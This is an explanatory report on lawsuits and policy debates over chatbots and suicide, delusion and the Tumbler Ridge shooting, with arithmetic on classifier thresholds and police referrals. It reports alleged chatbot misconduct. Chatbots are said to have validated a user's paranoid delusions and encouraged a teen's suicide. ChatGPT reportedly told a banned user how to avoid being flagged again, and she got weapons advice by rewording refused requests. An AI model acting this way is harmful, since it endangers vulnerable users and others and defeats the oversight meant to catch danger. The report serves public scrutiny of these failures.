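Adam Raine's parents cite test results from OpenAI's GPT-5 safety report in their *First Amended Complaint*. GPT-4o scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. The longer tests may also have had harder requests, so length may not explain the whole difference. The parents infer that OpenAI had tested the model's safety almost entirely with single questions, but this remains an allegation.

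#### A running score

A company could carry part of each message's score forward to the next. If s(t) is the classifier's score for message t, between 0 and 1, the running score S(t) starts at zero and changes as follows:

S(t) = 0.9 × S(t−1) + s(t)

Suppose a company reviews any message that scores 0.9 or more. It would never notice a user whose messages all score 0.4. A running score that loses a tenth of its value at each message, then adds the new message's score, would go from 0.40 to 0.76 to 1.08 for this user and pass 3 at message 14. It levels off at 4, where the tenth lost equals the 0.4 added. For a user whose messages all score 0.05, the running score levels off at 0.5, so a threshold of 3 easily separates the two users.

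The company would still need its single-message threshold. If the second user suddenly sent a message that scored 0.95, the running score would rise only to about 1.4, although that message might be the most urgent of all. A message's contribution to the running score also halves after about seven more messages. To detect a risk that builds over weeks, the company would have to make the score decay daily rather than with each message, and keep it when the user opens a new chat.

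#### The cost in false positives and privacy

A user with a high running score could be a suicidal teenager, a novelist writing about suicide, a psychiatric nurse or a widow whose husband killed himself. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a running score flagged 80% of these users and wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else, it would flag 1,200 real cases and about 5,000 false ones per million users, so about 19% of its flags would be correct.

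ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so nearly 5 million would be flagged each week. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 10,000 full-time staff. A company can tolerate that many false positives if a flag leads to a more careful answer or a hotline number, but not if it leads to a call to someone's parents.

The score would also be a lasting record of a person's state of mind, which a hacker or the other side in a custody dispute might want. Some people would stop confiding in the chatbot if they knew the record existed, including people the chatbot might have persuaded to see a doctor.

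OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that a model writes and ChatGPT can use in later chats. The company says it creates them only for rare, serious cases and keeps them for a limited time, but does not say how long. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a healthy user as suicidal, and the user might not know why.

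With these changes, safe responses in suicide and self-harm tests rose by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. A 50% rise could take the rate from 60% to 90%, or from 40% to 60%. In the second case, four in ten responses on these deliberately difficult tests would still be unsafe.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine of California began using ChatGPT for homework. His parents allege that it became his "confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August.

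The parents allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents say the company's systems never stopped a conversation, although the systems could do so and already refused requests for copyrighted text.

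If these figures are right, even a strict single-message threshold of 0.9 would have been crossed 23 times, so OpenAI did not need a running score to notice that Adam was in danger. The failure would then be in what OpenAI had arranged to happen after a flag. In its August 2025 statement, the company described a team that reviewed conversations in which users planned to hurt other people, but no such team for users who might hurt themselves.

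Adam's parents present the scores as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. If their lawyers produced any of them later by running the chat logs through the company's moderation software, those scores would show what the software could detect, but not what it flagged while Adam was alive. The parents also count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as by Adam, but that count would include any messages urging him to call a suicide hotline.

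The parents also allege that a photo Adam uploaded on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm risk. They say the photo clearly showed what he intended, and that months of earlier messages made it even clearer. Scoring each item separately leaves out that history. A running score could have helped, because it would already have been high when the photo arrived.

#### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also says he told ChatGPT that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it (Claims Journal, 2025). The company's court filing attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product (quoted in Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*).

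According to The Decoder, OpenAI accuses the parents of quoting the chats selectively and has given the court the full transcripts under seal. This is a fair complaint about any lawsuit built on excerpts, but because the transcripts are sealed, outsiders cannot check whether the rest helps the company.

The parents have to show that the conversations made a difference, and his earlier suicidal thoughts make that much harder. The 100 referrals are a weaker defence for OpenAI than they seem, because they show that the model repeatedly detected a crisis and that the company's main safeguard was to repeat advice that was not working. A school counsellor who gave a pupil the same phone number 100 times and told nobody else would be asked to justify it. The comparison is imperfect, because a counsellor knows who the pupil is and has a duty of care that courts have not yet placed on chatbot makers.

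#### Where the case stands

California has combined the case with similar ones in a single proceeding, and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved four co-lead counsel and a six-member steering committee to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the proceeding included 33 lawsuits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) from Focal News, a local news site.

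A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, while someone suing over a service usually has to prove the provider was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that choices such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate are design defects, like a fault in a car.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

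A federal judge in Florida had considered that question in an earlier case. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had designed the app to make children emotionally dependent, that characters had sexual conversations with her son, and that one posed as a therapist.

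Garcia also alleged that in Sewell's last exchange with a character modelled on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, the character asked him to "come home" to her. Taken alone, that message contains nothing for a filter to flag. Whether it encouraged him to die depends on what he and the character had said before, including any earlier talk of suicide.

The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument in a preliminary ruling and let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to hold that the output was speech, and she allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product in claims about its design. At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The ruling does not bind the California court hearing the cases against OpenAI.

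In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, but did not publish the terms. The case will therefore produce no finding on what caused Sewell's death and no appeal court ruling on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

In November 2025, Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, the largest product change by any company discussed here. A ban removes the risk of a long conversation more reliably than a filter does, as long as the company can tell who is under 18. It also cut off teenagers who relied on a character for companionship, so before the ban the company limited their daily use and then reduced it in stages.

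### A delusion that ended in a killing

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Both estates have sued OpenAI. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the lawsuits allege that ChatGPT validated Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him and persuaded him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose". They also allege that it failed to direct him to professional help.

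No court has tested these allegations. A self-harm filter is poorly suited to detect the danger they describe, because a man who writes that his mother is watching him has not threatened anyone, and his suspicion may be true. If the chatbot agrees, its reply becomes part of the conversation, and both can then treat the suspicion as established fact. A friend who heard the same story might ask for evidence or call the mother.

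OpenAI acknowledged a milder form of this problem in its August 2025 statement. It gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could "subtly reinforce" the belief by asking curious questions.

In October OpenAI published an example of how it had since trained ChatGPT to respond to delusions. A user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and ChatGPT acknowledges his fear but says plainly that no aircraft can do that. OpenAI reported that the updated model gave the intended kind of answer in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the version released in mid-August. The company chose these conversations because models tended to fail on them, so the failure rate in typical use would have been below 73%. The size of the gain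 still suggests that earlier training had done little to address delusions.

The two lawsuits involve different questions about causation. The state case, brought by the executor of Adams's estate, concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, while the federal case concerns Soelberg's suicide, according to the Daily Journal (2026). OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause its case because of the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law, Courthouse News reported.

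OpenAI argued against the Raines that the user had misused the product. That defence fits Adams's death poorly, because she was not the user. She took no part in the conversations and had no way to report them. OpenAI could argue instead that Soelberg's decision to kill her was his own, and that his illness might have led to violence without a chatbot. To answer that, the estate would need evidence of how his beliefs changed as he talked to ChatGPT, and the full logs could provide some of it.

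### What the prevalence figures show

In October 2025, OpenAI published separate estimates of how many users show signs of each of three kinds of trouble. News reports sometimes combine them. The third column below assumes 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
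| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one category, so the rows can't be added up. The company calls the estimates preliminary and says small differences in measurement can change them considerably. The estimates include some false positives, which the company had to accept to find enough of the real cases. They also leave out people who never mention their suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT.

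None of these numbers shows that ChatGPT made anyone ill. In government surveys, about 5% of American adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year. Any service with hundreds of millions of users therefore has many who are in crisis, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. A telephone helpline would have a far higher share of suicidal callers than ChatGPT has of suicidal users, but that would not mean that helplines cause suicide.

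Even a small fault could harm many people. If ChatGPT gave bad answers to 1% of the 1.2 million suicidal users, that would be 12,000 people in a week.

#### Clinical records

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for mentions of chatbots. After reading the matching notes, they identified 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Other patients had used chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their illness or to feel less lonely.

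The 38 patients were about 0.07% of the total, the same percentage as in OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. The match is a coincidence, since the Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years and OpenAI's is a share of ordinary users in a week. The Danish figure is probably too low, because a clinician who never asked about chatbots would have had nothing to write down. The notes also cannot show whether a delusion would have worsened without a chatbot, since a man who believes that his neighbours are sending him messages may also find confirmation in a television programme or a number plate.

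#### Evidence that chatbots help

Randomised trials are better evidence of an effect, and the best-known one had a favourable result. Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or to a waiting list. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among the depressed participants who used Therabot, considerably more than among those on the waiting list.

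People on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which tends to make any treatment look better. Unlike ChatGPT, Therabot was trained on conversations written by specialists, and staff monitored what it told participants. The trial shows that a closely supervised chatbot can help over four weeks, but it provides little evidence about the effects of using an unsupervised one for six months.

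For general companion chatbots, the evidence comes mostly from users' own accounts. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 30 of them volunteered that it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. People for whom the app had gone badly may have left before the survey, and nobody can check what the 30 would have done without it. But it would be wrong to ignore their accounts while accepting similar ones from people whom chatbots harmed. A rule that made chatbots end every conversation about suicide would take support away from users like these, some of whom might have nobody else awake to talk to.

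### What companies changed

OpenAI did not adopt such a rule. By October 2025 it had expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take a break, and begun to reroute sensitive conversations to safer models. It reported that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, where it had admitted weakness two months earlier. Expert clinicians also judged that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o. But the clinicians did not always share a standard for a good reply, and agreed on the same answers only 71% to 77% of the time.

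OpenAI introduced parental controls within about a month of the Raine lawsuit. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, restrict some features and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. The alert addresses the gap that the Raines describe, because it notifies someone who can reach the child in person. It works only if a parent has set up the link and the teenager has accepted it, and the parents least aware of a problem may be the least likely to set it up. In January 2026, OpenAI also began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, so that it could apply teenage protections to people who had not given their real age.

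#### Whether the changes work

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died after most of these measures were introduced. His parents allege that at about 2:10am on 30 March 2026 he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that it alerted nobody. He died 23 days later, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The family says that he had no history of mental illness, that ChatGPT had his age, and that on the night he died it helped him schedule a post for publication after his death. OpenAI introduced its safety summaries three weeks after he died.

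These are one side's allegations, and LBCI's report does not establish whether the parents had linked their account to his. The case would be hard to detect by monitoring for heavy use, because his family describes only occasional conversations over nearly three years, followed by three months of discussions about philosophy. Filters for despair could easily misclassify a teenager's questions about Seneca as homework.

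Outside testing found worse results than OpenAI's own. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, rated ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 18, an "unacceptable risk". Given more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, the chatbot offered no hotline, professional or other medical resource 25% of the time, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), which quotes Oregon's complaint. The prompts did not come from real teenagers in crisis, and an answer without a hotline number can still be kind and sensible. But offering a number is the simplest safeguard, and OpenAI had promised it for years.

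Oregon also alleges that until August 2026 any child over 13 could open an account without confirming a parent's permission, and that younger children could do so without an age check. It is one of a growing number of states that have sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states' main claim is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. A state can prove that a company misled parents without proving what caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases.

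### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

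California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires operators to have and publish a procedure for suicidal users. If they know that a user is a minor, they must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the child every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs, so it could cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT as well as an app like Character.AI.

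There is little evidence yet on whether either law prevents harm. The three-hour reminder would do nothing for a teenager who talks to a chatbot for forty minutes every night. It may not help a deluded user much either, since someone who thinks he has awakened a conscious machine already knows it isn't human.

Starting in July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The count will show that a referral procedure exists. However, a high count could mean either that the software identifies people in danger or that it keeps giving the same advice to people it is failing to help. By OpenAI's account, its conversations with Adam Raine would have added more than 100 referrals to the total.

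## Tumbler Ridge: a flagged account and no call to the police

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town of about 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

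Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account for violent content. The company closed the account and considered telling the police, but did not. Detection had worked, so the failure came at a later stage than in most of the cases described so far.

### What OpenAI confirmed and what others say

OpenAI gave its first statement on 20 February, reported in The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. Six days later, it disclosed the shooter's second ChatGPT account in a letter to the Canadian government, described in CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises The Wall Street Journal's reporting on the staff debate. The plaintiffs'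 version comes from lawsuits by victims, covered in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), and from a lawsuit by the province, covered in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

| Stage | OpenAI has confirmed | The Wall Street Journal reported | Plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, June 2025 | Abuse detection identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities" | The chats described gun violence | The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" |
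| Review | The company considered a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but saw no credible or imminent planning | About a dozen staff debated whether to alert the police, and some wanted to | Reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral |
| Decision | The company closed the account and made no referral | The company decided against calling the police | Leaders overruled the reviewers and put the company's image ahead of safety |
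| Second account | It got past systems meant to keep banned users out, and staff found it only after police named the attacker | No report on this point | OpenAI held a name, an email address and IP addresses for both accounts |

No court has tested the allegations, and the accounts of the review may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Reviewers could have judged the risk credible, as the province says, and managers could have replied that it was not imminent. OpenAI holds the notes from the June review, which would show whether they disagreed only on that point.

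### Where the outcome could have changed

#### The wording of the threshold

A rule that requires a danger to be both credible and imminent excludes someone who is serious about violence but has not chosen a date. The attack came eight months after the flag, so reviewers could have applied the rule correctly in June and still not reported a future killer. Imminence is a sensible test for deciding whether to send police immediately, but a poor one for deciding whether an investigator should look into someone within the month.

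There may not have been a plan to find in June. The FBI arrested James Cody Bryant of Bellingham, Washington, in October 2026 for allegedly conspiring in the murders. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say Bryant gave Van Rootselaar advice and money in the six months before the attack, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). Those six months began in about August 2025, after the ban, which fits OpenAI's statement that it had seen no planning.

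Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, wrote in the February letter that the company would refer the account to the police "if it were discovered today", as quoted in AFP's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026). The basic test for referral stayed the same, although OpenAI explained in April 2026 that a user might meet it without discussing the target, means or timing of an attack.

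The company could test its decision not to call the police by mixing the June chats with several hundred other flagged conversations and giving them to reviewers who do not know the case. It would learn whether they refer this account and how many others they refer. People who know that the user later killed eight people can easily say they would have reported the account, so asking them is a weaker check.

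#### Who decided, and who looked again

If the province is right, the outcome depended on who made the final decision about calling the police. A company could let two trained reviewers make a referral on their own authority and require any executive who wants to stop it to record the reason. This rule would probably have led to a call in June if events happened as the province says, but it would have changed nothing if the reviewers themselves thought the case didn't warrant a referral.

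OpenAI had another opportunity to report the account before February. O'Leary wrote in the letter that some of the policy changes were made "several months ago", so at least part of the new approach was probably in force before the attack. OpenAI could have applied it to accounts it had already banned for violence. If there were 5,000 of those and each took 15 minutes to reread, eight people could have reviewed them all in a month. Either OpenAI did no such review before the attack, or it did one and passed over an account that it now says it would report.

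#### The second account

Van Rootselaar moved to a second account soon after the ban, according to Mother Jones, whose reporter reviewed large parts of her chat history and spoke to unnamed sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT what had happened to the first account. The chatbot reportedly explained why her messages had been flagged and advised her on how to avoid another flag.

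If that is accurate, a banned user told the company's own software that she had returned. A classifier that detected users describing an earlier ban for violent content could have sent the conversation to a reviewer. It would also flag complaints about video game bans, but a reviewer could dismiss most of those in seconds.

Matching account details is another way to find a returning user. An IP address alone is weak evidence, because hundreds of people at a school or on a mobile network can share one. A matching name in a town of 2,700 is much stronger evidence. OpenAI has not explained why its checks missed the second account, but a false name or a new email address could have prevented a simple match. The province claims that the company held identifying details for both accounts, but those details may not have been the same.

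Most of the reported conversations about acquiring and modifying weapons date from after the ban. Mother Jones says that ChatGPT sometimes refused, but that Van Rootselaar often got an answer by repeating or rewording the request. ChatGPT once called a photo of a gun part she had made "super cute". She also used it to discuss explosives, suicide and fantasies about mass shootings.

This makes the missed return at least as serious as the decision in June. When OpenAI closed the first account without a referral, it stopped being able to monitor a user it had reason to worry about and gave nobody else the chance to watch her. Leaving the account open for surveillance would have been worse, because ChatGPT would have kept answering her. But the company could treat a return after a ban for violence as new evidence and refer anyone who comes back and raises the same subject, since few harmless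 users are likely to do both.

#### What the police could have done

British Columbia says in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had dealt with her over her mental health and had been to the family home after she started a fire while on drugs, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). She had also apparently made a game on the children's platform Roblox that simulated a shooting in a mall.

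OpenAI's reviewers saw the chats but didn't know about her history with the police, who hadn't seen the chats. Suppose the chats alone implied a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, and a history like hers was ten times as common among future attackers as among other flagged users. Someone who knew about both would put the chance at about 1 in 100. That is still low, but it would justify talking to the family and asking about guns in the house.

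Calling the police might not have prevented the shooting. Police can seldom arrest someone for violent fantasies, and a visit in June would have left her eight months to start again. Officers might have spoken to her mother, warned the school or asked a court to restrict her access to guns, but any of those steps could have failed. OpenAI has argued in court that the case involves British Columbia's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. The company is trying to have the lawsuits moved to Canada, but its list fairly shows how many other people would have had to act on a warning.

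### What the chat logs can settle

OpenAI gave the logs to the RCMP after the shooting, refused to give them to the provincial government, and fought in court to keep them sealed. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal court for Northern California, ordered their release with narrow redactions, including for tactical advice and guidance on making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation. The judge noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy.

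The logs should show how specific the June 2025 messages were, which is the best available test of OpenAI's claim that the messages contained no credible or imminent planning. The logs will also put the published excerpts in context. According to the ruling, the user had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. A company with that information could consider contacting a parent as well as the police, though OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until that autumn.

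The conversations alone cannot show what staff said to each other or who made the decision. OpenAI also has not told Mother Jones whether its systems ever flagged the second account. If they did, someone may have had a chance to act in the months or weeks before the attack. Otherwise, the filters missed repeated discussions of weapons and mass murder.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is seeking some of the missing records. In February, the office asked OpenAI for information on its policies and its software's interactions with Van Rootselaar. It opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and issued a formal order in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

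Even complete records could not show what Van Rootselaar would have done without ChatGPT. She had a history of psychiatric hospitalisation and, if prosecutors are right, a human accomplice she messaged every day.

### How many harmless people would a company report?

Because future attackers are so rare, false positives far outnumber true ones here too. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, of whom 100 will go on to attack someone. A filter catches 90% of the future attackers and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else:

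true flags: 0.90 × 100 = 90

false flags: 0.0001 × 1 billion ≈ 100,000

Reviewers read all of these conversations. They refer 80% of the true cases to the police, along with 1% of the false ones:

true referrals: 0.80 × 90 = 72

false referrals: 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000

precision: 72 ÷ 1,072 ≈ 7%

About 14 of every 15 reports therefore concern someone who was not going to attack anyone, and 28 of the 100 attackers go unreported. Reading the conversations is feasible, since at 15 minutes each it would take about 14 full-time staff a year.

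Whether 7% is acceptable depends on what the police do next. If they stop a quarter of the 72 attackers, they prevent 18 attacks, and about 56 people are mistakenly reported for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that if a mistaken report meant an awkward conversation with police at the door. If 1% of the mistaken reports led to a wrongful arrest or an injury, 10 people would suffer one. Preventing 18 attacks may still justify that, even though those 10 people would have done nothing except type.

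A rule can be worth having even if loosening it is not worthwhile. Suppose the company tells reviewers to be less strict, so that they refer 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones. They would find nine more attackers and report 4,000 more harmless people, or about 444 for each additional attacker. A government that looked only at the average across all cases would miss how many harmless people were reported to find the last few attackers.

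These estimates depend heavily on how many users are future attackers, which nobody knows. If the billion users included only 10, precision would fall to about 0.7% with the same filter and reviewers.

The precision would also be hard to measure from real outcomes. When the police talk someone out of an attack, the case looks like a false positive because no attack happens. Some users who were never going to commit a mass shooting may be abusing a partner or approaching a breakdown, so a report counted as false in this calculation could still do some good.

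### Arguments over a lower threshold

The best argument for reporting more users is that the company may be the only one that knows about a threat. Once its staff have read someone's messages and banned them, much of the intrusion on privacy has already happened, and a ban alone does little to protect the public. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the EU and the US already let it share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. The policy allowed OpenAI to call the police in June 2025 but did not require it to.

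The objections became public that August, when OpenAI disclosed its policy on police referrals. Al-Sibai collected the reactions in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Critics said that armed officers often make a mental health crisis worse, and Al-Sibai noted that police had killed a man in such a crisis earlier that year. She also asked how the company would stop people from posing as someone else and typing threats to get that person's home raided. A public defender worried about lawyers, whose work involves writing about crimes. Others expected governments to push the company to report much more than threats of violence.

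OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for conversations with a chatbot to have the privacy people expect from a therapist, lawyer or doctor. People with frightening thoughts that they do not want to act on would benefit most from talking, but they also have the most reason to fear being reported. They may stop confiding in ChatGPT, while determined attackers can switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company reads their conversations.

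A case in Brazil shows how a referral can harm the person reported. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer says investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, they could not tell whether he or the chatbot had introduced an idea, which they would need to know to judge his intent.

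The referral may have saved a child or led to a man being jailed for things he would never have done. Either way, a company that reports a user should hand over both sides of the relevant conversation.

The arguments favor relaxing the imminence requirement but keeping a demanding test of credibility. The imminence requirement excludes people who seriously intend violence but have set no date, while a looser credibility test would bring in thousands of novelists and angry teenagers. The report could go to threat-assessment specialists, who can check other records before anyone visits the person's home.

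#### The therapist's duty to warn

Psychotherapists have faced this problem for half a century. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

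US law does not normally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The court made an exception because of the relationship between therapist and patient. The negligence claims against OpenAI may depend on whether a judge finds a similar relationship between a chatbot company and a user whose messages its staff have read.

The comparison is imperfect. A therapist has training, knows the patient and can ask more questions at the next session, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI sees text from a stranger who may be writing a story. A therapist with 50 patients might hear one serious threat in years of practice, while the filter in the earlier example produces 100,000 false flags. A duty that is manageable for a therapist could lead a company to report every doubtful case to avoid being sued.

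The Tarasoff case also shows that a call to the police may not be enough. The therapist called them, which OpenAI did not do, but Tarasoff was still killed.

Canadian law offers a better model for wording the threshold. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada considered when a danger to the public justifies breaking lawyer-client confidentiality. It asked whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether that risk was of serious injury or death, and whether the danger was imminent. But the court took imminence to mean a sense of urgency, and said that a threat does not always need a time limit. If OpenAI's reviewers had read its rule that way in June 2025, they could have reported someone who had no date in mind, as long as the other evidence was strong.

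### What OpenAI changed

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa in February. The company then promised in a letter to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and to better detect banned users who return. Solomon replied that he had not seen a detailed plan for doing this, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

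Altman apologised in April in a letter to the town's newspaper, writing that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police to the account it banned in June. David Eby, British Columbia's premier at the time, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The letter went further than the company's February statement, which had defended the decision by citing the threshold, though an apology is not an admission of legal fault.

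On 30 October OpenAI published its first figure for referrals, more than 200 between July and September 2026. That is roughly one for every 4 million weekly users, if ChatGPT still had the 800 million it had a year earlier. Rijo points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say which countries the reports went to or how many led to charges. OpenAI claimed that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories, one about the farmer in Brazil. Without figures for earlier quarters, nobody can tell whether Tumbler Ridge made the company more willing to call the police.

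OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists a far larger number for child safety, with 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Detecting this material is very different from assessing violent messages, because an abuse image is illegal in itself and hash-matching can often identify a known one. When reviewers assess a violent message, which is usually legal, they have to predict what its author will do.

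OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would give teenagers less practical information about weapons, even when a question looks harmless, and would be able to end a chat with someone who keeps returning to the idea of hurting another person. The limit on weapons information would have applied to the later conversations in this case if the software had recognised the user as a minor. Ending a chat is a weaker measure, because someone whom a ban did not stop can open another chat.

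The company promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to including particular figures. The most useful would be how many users it banned for violence, how many of them it caught coming back, how many it reported to the police, and what the police found when they followed up.

### The lawsuits and the law

Relatives of victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, and witnesses from the school announced another 30 in September, as Chiang (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. Eby blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation. On 21 September the province and the local school district sued the company and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. They want changes to ChatGPT and compensation for costs, including a new school to replace the one that never reopened.

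OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province argued in November that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the records of the internal review, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Both descriptions are accurate, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence about its decision in June, while most of the evidence about what a call to the police would have achieved is in Canada.

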